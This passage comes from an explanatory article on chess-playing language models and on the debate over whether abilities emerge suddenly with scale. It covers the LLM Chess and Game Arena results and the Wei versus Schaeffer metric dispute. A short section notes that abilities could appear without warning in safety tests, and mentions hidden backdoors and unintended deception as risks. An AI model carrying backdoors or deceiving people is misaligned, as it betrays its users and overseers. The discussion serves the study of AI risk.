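In late 2025, the largest test of full games was *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 50 models. Each model played 30 games as Black against a program that chose legal moves at random. At each turn, the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it repeatedly failed to answer in the required form.

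Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer, won 45% of their games against the random player on average, while ordinary language models won 0.7%. The random player checkmated the ordinary models in under 3% of games, but 72% of their games ended because they did not follow the instructions. Some models followed the instructions and still could not beat the random player. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, drew 29 of its 30 games and lost the other. A win rate near zero can therefore reflect trouble with the format of the test as well as weak chess.

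Kolasani and colleagues checked how much the format mattered by changing it for two reasoning models, both set to low effort. The scores below count a draw as half a win:

| Format of the test | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model requests the board and legal moves | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| The prompt supplies both, and the model only has to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| The board arrives in FEN instead of as a diagram | 63.3% | 95.0% |
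| No list of legal moves is available | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Thirty games are too few to settle small differences, but some of these differences are large. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini lost 25 points and o4-mini gained 13, which widened o4-mini's lead from 12 points to 50. The size of that lead therefore depends heavily on a formatting choice that has little to do with chess skill.

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much reasoning they write, and raising it can improve their play. When Kolasani and colleagues raised it from low to medium for o4-mini, blunders fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of its moves, and moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The same setting can produce very different amounts of text in different models. In the puzzle tests of Lesort and colleagues, Flash Lite wrote about 14 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200,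 with both set to low.

In LLM Chess, OpenAI's o3 at low effort played against a chess engine and rated 758 on a scale based on Chess.com, slightly above the site's average player. That is about 900 points below the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from two years earlier. The gap doesn't show that language models became worse at chess, because the two ratings come from different scales and the test conditions differed. In the standard format of LLM Chess, models aren't given the earlier moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was very good at continuing a game from that kind of record.

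Models can also be tested against one another. In August 2025, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition run by the data-science platform Kaggle. The Spectator observed that the openings in such games often make sense, presumably because the models repeat what they have read, and that serious errors come later. In one game of the final, o3 gave away its queen on move 12, and Grok 4 lost its own a few moves later.

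Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe the larger competition that Kaggle built afterwards, in which every pair of models played 40 games. The models received the position and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves, and they forfeited the game after four invalid attempts at a move. Ratings in this competition are relative, with the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, set to 0:

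| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 |

Newer and more expensive models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 rated no higher than o3, an earlier model from the same company, and Google's Flash was level with the more expensive Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models for general use, but its rating implies a score of about half a point in forty games against o3. The order changed completely in the poker part of the same competition, where Claude Opus 4.5 won money overall and Gemini 3 Pro lost it. General capability therefore does not fully explain the chess ratings, and a large part of the gap must come from something specific to chess, such as the amount of chess in training.

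Memorised openings do not explain the ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeated the competition from 20 different opening positions, and the order hardly changed. According to Stockfish's evaluations, the models were about equal early in the game, and differences emerged in the middle. The weaker models also made most of their invalid attempts in the second half of the game, when positions no longer resembled anything they could have memorised.

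### Puzzles and human solvers

Puzzles avoid some of the problems of testing models on full games, where one illegal move can ruin the result after forty good ones. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 100 positions written in FEN, each with one best move. Epoch AI generated them by having Stockfish play games that began with six random moves on each side, so the positions do not appear in any other source. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%.

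Epoch also gave five human players 20 puzzles each:

| Player's rating | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

The best two people scored almost twice as high as the best model at launch, even though their puzzles were somewhat harder. AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on those puzzles than on the full set. The comparison is rough because each person had only 20 puzzles. A player rated 2035 solved five more puzzles than one rated 2265.

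The way the test was run affected scores on this benchmark too. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude had often run out of tokens without submitting a move, which the benchmark had counted as a wrong answer. Epoch AI then released a second version, in which a model that runs out of tokens has to give its best move immediately, and retested every model it could. Scores stayed broadly similar, but Epoch withdrew the old ones because they were not exactly comparable with the new ones.

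### A chess network inside a language model

The strongest chess player among models that can discuss their moves is Queen, which combines an existing language model with an existing chess network and so is not a general language model in the usual sense. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built it at Princeton University and describe it in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. The language model has 3 billion parameters and had little chess in its training. The chess network, from Leela Chess Zero, has 240 million parameters and plays at a near-superhuman level without search. Extra layers let the language model read the chess network's internal representation of a position while it writes.

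Queen trained in three stages. It first learned to answer questions about where the pieces stood, which moves were legal and how the board would look several moves later. ChessQA, a 2025 benchmark by Wen, Tang and Anderson, also uses questions about chess, but to measure how well language models recognise strategic themes. Next, Queen trained on about 8,400 explanations of positions by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Finally, it went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, Queen analysed the positions that would follow from its three most promising moves, another language model merged the three analyses into one, and Queen trained on the results that passed a check by Stockfish. This loop resembles AlphaZero's, but uses written analysis in place of search counts.

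Queen's rating rose from 1782 after the second stage to 2697 after the third, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the Lichess scale. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both at high effort, although Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that Queen has about a thousandth as many parameters as such models. Each rating is based on 32 games, which gives a margin of error of roughly 160 points either way by the formula Kolasani and colleagues use. Queen's lead is too large for this error to explain, but the 130-point gap between the other two is too small to show which is stronger.

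To find out what the chess network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that instead received a written list of the pieces and their squares. Its rating was 514. This should be compared with the 1782 that Queen had reached at the same stage, because the reduced version did not go through the seven later rounds. The 514 is better read as a floor than as a measurement, since another model received the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. On tactical puzzles, the share of positions in which the first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

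A different version kept the chess network but skipped the first stage of training. It also rated 514, and it avoided a mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles. So a near-superhuman chess network was no help to a language model that had not learned to read it. The number of parameters explains very little of these results, because the version without the chess network was only modestly smaller than Queen and the version without the first stage was the same size as Queen.

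### Size among the other differences

Small networks can also beat much larger ones if their training data suits the task. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. It outscored ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 600 checkmate puzzles. It also did better than C1-4B, the model that lost all 32 games in the Princeton test, on puzzles covering 20 themes. C1-4B is a language model with 4 billion parameters and special training in chess explanations.

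To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would need a family of general models trained on the same data in the same way, and tested with prompts and effort settings that suit each model. The Galactica family comes closest, but its largest model, with 120 billion parameters, still had accuracy near chance. The large improvement came in later models, whose developers mostly do not publish their size and changed many other things between releases. Wei and colleagues were right that the largest models of 2022 failed at chess, and later language models did learn to play it. But the later results are weak evidence that size made the difference, and they cannot show whether the ability would appear suddenly or gradually if only size changed.

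## The case that some abilities appear suddenly with scale

In 2022, no language model did better than chance on 45 tasks in the BIG-Bench suite, including checkmate in one move. Wei and colleagues found that on 67 other tasks, small models scored near chance, but scores rose well above it at some larger size. They concluded that larger models can gain abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones.

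### Flat curves and steep rises

Wei and colleagues did not train any models. They plotted published results for five families against training compute: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The smallest model had 2.1 million parameters. The largest, with 540 billion, took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3. The main cases were these:

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Smallest model well above chance | Its training compute (FLOP) |
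|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2×10^22 |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 10^23 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 3×10^23 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 5×10^23 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 5×10^23 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 5×10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |

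The arithmetic test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully where people often believe something false. Its developers selected questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, so GPT-3's failure at every size is weak evidence about scale. The Gopher models provide fairer evidence, and only the largest did better than chance.

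The table also shows that Gopher had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so we can't tell from its results how steep the rise was. LaMDA's arithmetic results are better evidence of a steep rise. LaMDA came in 13 sizes, and its scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose between two models, the larger of which had a little more than twice the parameters and used about five times the compute.

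The best example of an ability that surprised experts comes from the Word in Context test. The model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and another about a loan. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Chinchilla also failed. PaLM then succeeded by scaling to 540 billion parameters, without that change of design.

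### Smooth loss and the worry about safety

A few months before Wei and colleagues published their survey, Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly while the overall loss fell smoothly. In the main example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the largest scored 60%. In the third, less dramatic example, the share of a Google model's programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

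Ganguli and colleagues worried that developers would have good reason to build larger models without knowing which particular abilities those models would have. Because loss is predictable, a company can calculate how much a larger model will improve on average and what that will cost, which makes the investment less risky. If a dangerous ability followed the same curve as three-digit addition, safety tests on smaller models would give no warning. Wei and colleagues raised a similar concern about future models, and listed hidden backdoors, unintended deception and harmful content among the possible risks.

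It is also hard to know what to test for. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants from Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, a task nobody had designed the models for and a use the researchers strongly opposed. Accuracy rose with size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend was 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. But the bias grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so a harmful ability can go unnoticed even when it doesn't appear suddenly.

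### Sorting the tasks in BIG-Bench

Most of the cases Wei and colleagues counted come from the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-Bench). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), teams from OpenAI, Google and the wider software community built it, and human experts checked the tasks and provided scores for comparison. The tasks range from unscrambling words to matching Swahili proverbs with English ones.

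Researchers often use a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), it consists of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater when its developers chose them. They kept only tasks scored by exact match or multiple choice, the kinds of metric that critics later blamed for false jumps.

Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand:

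| How scores changed with scale | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Stayed near chance until a large GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Stayed near chance until a PaLM model | 42 |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 |
| Fitted none of these patterns, or had too little data | 40 |

Slightly more than half of the 125 tasks in the first three rows showed the emergent pattern. The team admitted that "near chance" was partly a matter of judgement. The 42 PaLM cases are also based on a model family with only three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before.

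The sorting showed no clear pattern in which abilities emerge. Emergence was unusually common in tasks involving analogies, word senses and truthfulness, and less common in mathematics than the team expected. Even closely related tasks behaved differently. Performance improved smoothly on several simple arithmetic tasks, but not on one with modified arithmetic. In chess, models gradually got better at keeping track of a game while their ability to find checkmate stayed at chance.

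### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also apply the term "emergent" to techniques that help large models but do nothing for small ones, or make them worse. Their main example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. In a study of this technique, also led by Jason Wei, one problem was to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt's example gave only an answer. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

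Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
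| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered without it. The large models benefited from the content of the reasoning steps. When the researchers had the largest LaMDA model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give its reasoning only after the answer, its accuracy stayed at about 6%.

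A different metric could not easily remove this kind of result, because any score that rises with accuracy would still put chain-of-thought prompting behind in the small models and ahead in the large ones. But the reversal doesn't have to be sudden. In LaMDA, the accuracy difference between chain-of-thought and answer-only prompting went from −2.2 percentage points to −1.7, −1.6, +2.5 and +7.8 as size increased, which looks more like a gradual crossing than a jump. The rise was much steeper on the task of joining the last letters of two words. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's accuracy went from under 20% at 8 billion parameters to about 85% at 62 billion, while answer-only prompting stayed below 8% at every size.

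Other techniques started to help at very different model sizes. Training LaMDA models to write out intermediate results improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and at first helped only those with 68 billion or more.

### The objection about metrics

Wei and colleagues knew that a metric could make gradual progress look sudden. Exact string match can hide small gains at each step of a problem until they add up. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time, independently, it solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% per step, it solves 60%. Berti and colleagues recount that BIG-Bench's developers had already seen some jumps disappear when they gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues later made this effect of metrics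 the centre of their case against emergence.

Wei and colleagues answered that many of their examples, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and Word in Context, are classification tasks. A model only has to choose among fixed options, so errors cannot build up over a long answer. This is a good reply to the problem of compounding errors, but the metric still has a threshold, because a multiple-choice answer counts as correct only when the right option has the highest probability.

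They also argued that a strict metric for final answers cannot explain why the intermediate steps improve from chance to better than chance. But they did not measure the accuracy of those steps separately, so they left open whether the steps improved suddenly or gradually.

For three tasks with written answers, the researchers also tested metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one. The jump appeared under every metric. The researchers left out word unscrambling because these metrics mostly give credit for whole words, which makes them little use when the answer is a single word.

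Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks that were emergent in LaMDA. Loss fell steadily as models grew, even among those with up to 27 billion parameters, whose accuracy was still near chance. They conceded that small models were improving in ways that accuracy did not capture, but they could not use loss to predict where accuracy would rise.

Two findings still support the case despite this concession. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply, and a change of metric alone would not produce such a bend. On the three classification tasks, loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, which can happen when a model's probabilities become less extreme. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.01 on another. Its average loss is 2.3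 for both right and wrong options. A larger model that gives every option 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 for both, even though its probabilities do not favor the right option. In LaMDA, the probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at a larger size, where accuracy also rose. Some of the early fall in loss may therefore have had little to do with the ability being tested. The evidence is thin, since one of the three tasks had only 32 questions.

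### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues found that the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, though both had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's training data might explain the difference, because it had more code and more text in other languages than LaMDA's. Another possible reason is that PaLM splits numbers into separate digits. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because training so many large models would have been too expensive.

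The chain-of-thought results are consistent with this. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20 points on GSM8K from writing out its working, while LaMDA with 137 billion gained fewer than 8, despite having almost twice the training compute.

Further training could also change the results without making a model larger. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes briefly training the largest PaLM model further with a different objective. The model's score rose from 69.1% to 86.1% on detecting sarcasm, and from 55.3% to 67.0% on a BIG-Bench task about following directions, which Wei and colleagues had listed among those that no model could do. The average score over 21 difficult tasks rose less, from 64.3% to 67.7%, and some scores fell.

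The benefit of instruction training first appeared at 68 billion parameters, but it soon appeared in a model of a different design with 11 billion. An ability can still rise suddenly within each model family when the threshold differs between families, but these differences make it harder to predict the scale at which the next rise will occur.

Wei and colleagues also suggested that scale might not be the best horizontal axis. When they plotted MMLU scores against a measure of how well models predicted Wikipedia text, the curves looked much the same as they did against scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported that performance on three BIG-Bench tasks showed tipping points when plotted against loss.

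### The same tests today

Newer models have far surpassed these results. Leading models now regularly score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. Some of the improvement comes from familiarity with the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8% of the questions, and changing the wording lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points. A drop of that size would still leave today's models far above the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, where PaLM set a record of 56.9% in 2022, Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old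 model.

Word in Context has proved harder. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) found that open models still struggled with it, and that they did better when the prompt listed the word's possible meanings. Human reviewers judged that many apparent errors came from ambiguous labels, or from models drawing finer distinctions between meanings than the people who wrote the answers. Low scores can therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as the same meaning, as well as a lack of ability.

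The best models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025, when *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 of its tasks with harder ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) still counts BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, because it judges saturation by whether a test can separate the top models from one another, not by whether they score highly. The study excluded the full BIG-Bench suite because it lacked up-to-date results.

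BIG-Bench Hard includes several tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported in 2022 that performance stayed flat as models grew, such as multistep arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them. They had called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence, and models later learned them. But as with chess, developers had by then changed much more than model size.

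## The case that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues accepted that accuracy could hide early progress in small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this could explain the jumps themselves. They said that models in a family get steadily better at predicting each token as they grow, and that a jump appears when researchers score this improvement with a strict metric. Jumps also look more sudden when test sets are too small to register rare successes and when there are wide gaps between the sizes of the largest models. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

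Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* notes that nobody in this dispute denies that large models complete tasks that smaller ones can't. Schaeffer and colleagues question whether this ability appears sharply and unpredictably.

### From falling loss to a sudden rise

The derivation starts from the power law for loss, L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative. Since the loss on a token is −log p, a model with N parameters gives the correct token a probability of

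p = exp(−L) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If an answer has k tokens, exact string match requires all of them to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues treat errors on different tokens as independent, so the chance of a perfect answer is

exact match ≈ p^k

Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives an average of

edit distance ≈ k(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics behave like this:

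| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each 0.1 increase in p reduces the average number of errors per answer by 0.5, whether the model is weak or strong. But the exact-match score rises by less than one percentage point when p goes from 0.3 to 0.4, and by 41 points when p goes from 0.9 to 1.

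Suppose that α is −0.5 and that a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 1.2 per token (both values are invented). As models grow from a billion parameters to 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion, exact match on five-token answers rises from 0.2% to 15%, 55% and 83%, while edit distance falls from 3.5 to 1.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Someone who tested only models of up to a billion parameters would see no sign of the ability under exact match, although the billion-parameter model would already get three digits in ten right.

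The formula also weakens the contrast between the two metrics. Requiring five correct tokens instead of one multiplies the loss in the exponent by five. With α at −0.5, a 25-fold cut in parameters would have the same effect. On the usual logarithmic axis, the curve for five-token answers therefore has the same shape as the curve for a single token, but lies further to the right. Edit distance follows the single-token curve turned upside down. So exact match delays the rise without making it steeper, and the ability seems to appear suddenly because more of the tested models fall on the flat part of the curve. In a 2024 interview about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda said that accuracy is an exponential function of the loss even for one token, so it can rise rapidly without a long answer.

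### Successes too rare to measure

A model that gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.3 gets the whole answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. The test can't register anything between 0% and 1%, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. With 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right, enough to show that it has some ability.

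Edit distance doesn't need such a large test. The 100 questions contain 500 tokens, and the model gets about 150 of them right, so its partial success is obvious. Researchers can still use exact match, but they need far more questions to distinguish a weak model from one with no ability.

### Errors that come together

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but they assume independence because the resulting curves resemble the published jumps. They also acknowledge in the appendix that one step is a very rough approximation.

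How much the choice of metric matters depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of the digits right in five-digit answers. If the errors are independent, 59% of its answers are perfect. But if the model gets every digit right on 90% of the questions and every digit wrong on the rest, 90% of its answers are perfect. With errors clustered this way, exact match rises together with the share of correct digits, so the choice between the two metrics could not explain a jump.

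*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy does not fit p^k, which assumes the same independent error rate for every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this to errors concentrating in a small number of key tokens, while grammar and the preceding text largely determine the others. With a 1% error rate on every token, only 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors. If only ten of the tokens carried that risk, the figure would be 90%. The number of difficult tokens therefore matters more than the length of the answer. Although p^k is unreliable for calculating a particular model's score, scores can still stay near zero on a task that requires several difficult steps until the model performs each step fairly reliably.

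### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, because OpenAI let outsiders query its models. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs with both metrics, so any difference between the curves had to come from the scoring.

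Performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped suddenly when measured by exact match, but improved steadily with model size when measured by token edit distance. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^k implies, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Chance is very low here, since random digits would match a five-digit answer only once in 100,000 attempts, but the result shows that the published zeros were partly due to small tests.

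The experiment is weaker evidence about how smooth the rise was. OpenAI offered four model sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. In GPT-3's published results, arithmetic began to improve at 13 billion parameters, which falls inside the 26-fold gap between the two largest of these sizes. A line through the four points could look smooth even if performance jumped within that gap.

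Berti and colleagues add that even the edit-distance curves have irregularities, and that the paper includes no statistical test of how well its formula fits. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the larger test. This axis helps show that a small model scores 0.1% rather than zero, but it also makes a rise from 10% to 100% look the same size as one from 0.1% to 1%. On the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. The larger test is evidence against the claim that small models had no ability, but it doesn't explain this large increase in accuracy.

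Berti and colleagues also object that edit distance ignores how far a wrong answer is from the right number. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000, yet the edit distance is 1, the same as for 9723. This is a problem if partial credit is meant to reflect numerical closeness. It weakens the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues less, because they need only show that the models' success at individual digits improved gradually.

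### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

Other companies kept their models private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if large models gain abilities suddenly, a jump should appear under every reasonable metric for a task, whereas jumps created by the choice of metric should appear mostly under a few harsh metrics.

They looked for jumps with an emergence score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) traces this score to BIG-Bench's developers, who called it breakthroughness. For a family of models in order of size, it is

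emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in performance from one model to the next. The score is positive if the best-performing model is larger than the worst-performing one. Because the formula uses the median, one large step barely affects the denominator, so a model family whose performance stays flat and then jumps gets a high score. BIG-Bench's linearity score is the same formula with the mean in place of the median, so a single large step lowers it.

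Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5. According to their survey, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100. Berti and colleagues argue that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. The cutoff of 100 is strict. Even a family that went from 0% to 100% would need a median step of less than one percentage point to pass it. A family with only three sizes, such as PaLM, can never score above 2, however large its jump, because the median of its two steps is their average.

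By this score, at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Since the score can only suggest a jump, the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey, had compiled by hand. The listed cases involved only four metrics, and more than 92% of the cases used either multiple choice grade or exact string match.

The metric explanation predicts this pattern, but the 92% is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of all BIG-Bench results that used these two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. Counting how many of the 39 metrics show jumps has a similar weakness, because some of them, such as a gender-minority stereotype score, suit very few tasks. Comparing different metrics on the same task and the same models is a stronger test.

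### LaMDA under the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues made that comparison with LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which the family's scores jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. However, the sample was small. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, because a fourth, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

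Each answer here is a single choice, so an explanation based on the metric has to rely on the threshold in multiple choice grade. A threshold produces a jump on one question, but the average over hundreds of questions will still rise gradually if models cross the threshold at different sizes on different questions. The average jumps only if models cross it on many questions at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

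*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues that the Brier score, like cross-entropy loss, can fall without any gain in ability. Suppose a model answers questions with two options by putting all its probability on one of them at random. Its average Brier score is 0.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better, although it knows no more about the answers. The paper calculates that spreading probability evenly would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four LaMDA tasks, and says that only lower scores are evidence of ability. A smooth curve that starts above these values may therefore reflect both small models becoming less overconfident and larger ones learning the task.

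### Jumps by chance

Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. Anyone who examines enough graphs will find some that jump by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. Multiplying these gives 88,000 combinations, although the paper gives the total as about a million. Even 88,000 is probably too high, because many of the metrics apply to only a few tasks. If one in a thousand of those 88,000 combinations jumped by chance, there would still be 88 false cases.

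Small test sets make such accidents more likely. On 32 questions with two options each, a model that guesses will get at least 21 right about one time in 18. But luck is a poor explanation for the jump in arithmetic, where both GPT-3 and LaMDA went from near zero to clear success. Repeating the suspicious cases with new questions would distinguish luck from the choice of metric, because a jump that comes from p^k should reappear and a lucky one should not.

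### Manufacturing jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to create jumps by changing only the metric. They used families of image models that improved smoothly, because they knew of no abrupt jumps in the abilities of such models.

One family consisted of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks grew, their average squared reconstruction error fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs it rose suddenly. A second family, of small transformers, learned to identify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters increased gradually with size, but when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a group was right, the curve resembled GPT-3's published jump on MMLU. A third experiment repeated this test with handwritten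 digits.

Miranda compares this to an intervention, in which the experimenter changes one variable and observes the effect. The experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump in models that improve smoothly, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models, since other causes could produce similar curves. The researchers could also search for cutoffs that produced jumps, whereas the developers of BIG-Bench's tasks mostly chose their metrics without trying to produce them.

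### A narrower claim than the headlines

The wording of the paper's conclusion changed during review. In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

The published version also says that the paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It says some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. The researchers could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private. The paper adds that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that the researchers knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

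Schaeffer was less cautious in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric, and he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that forecast, because they all rescored existing models.

### What rescoring leaves unexplained

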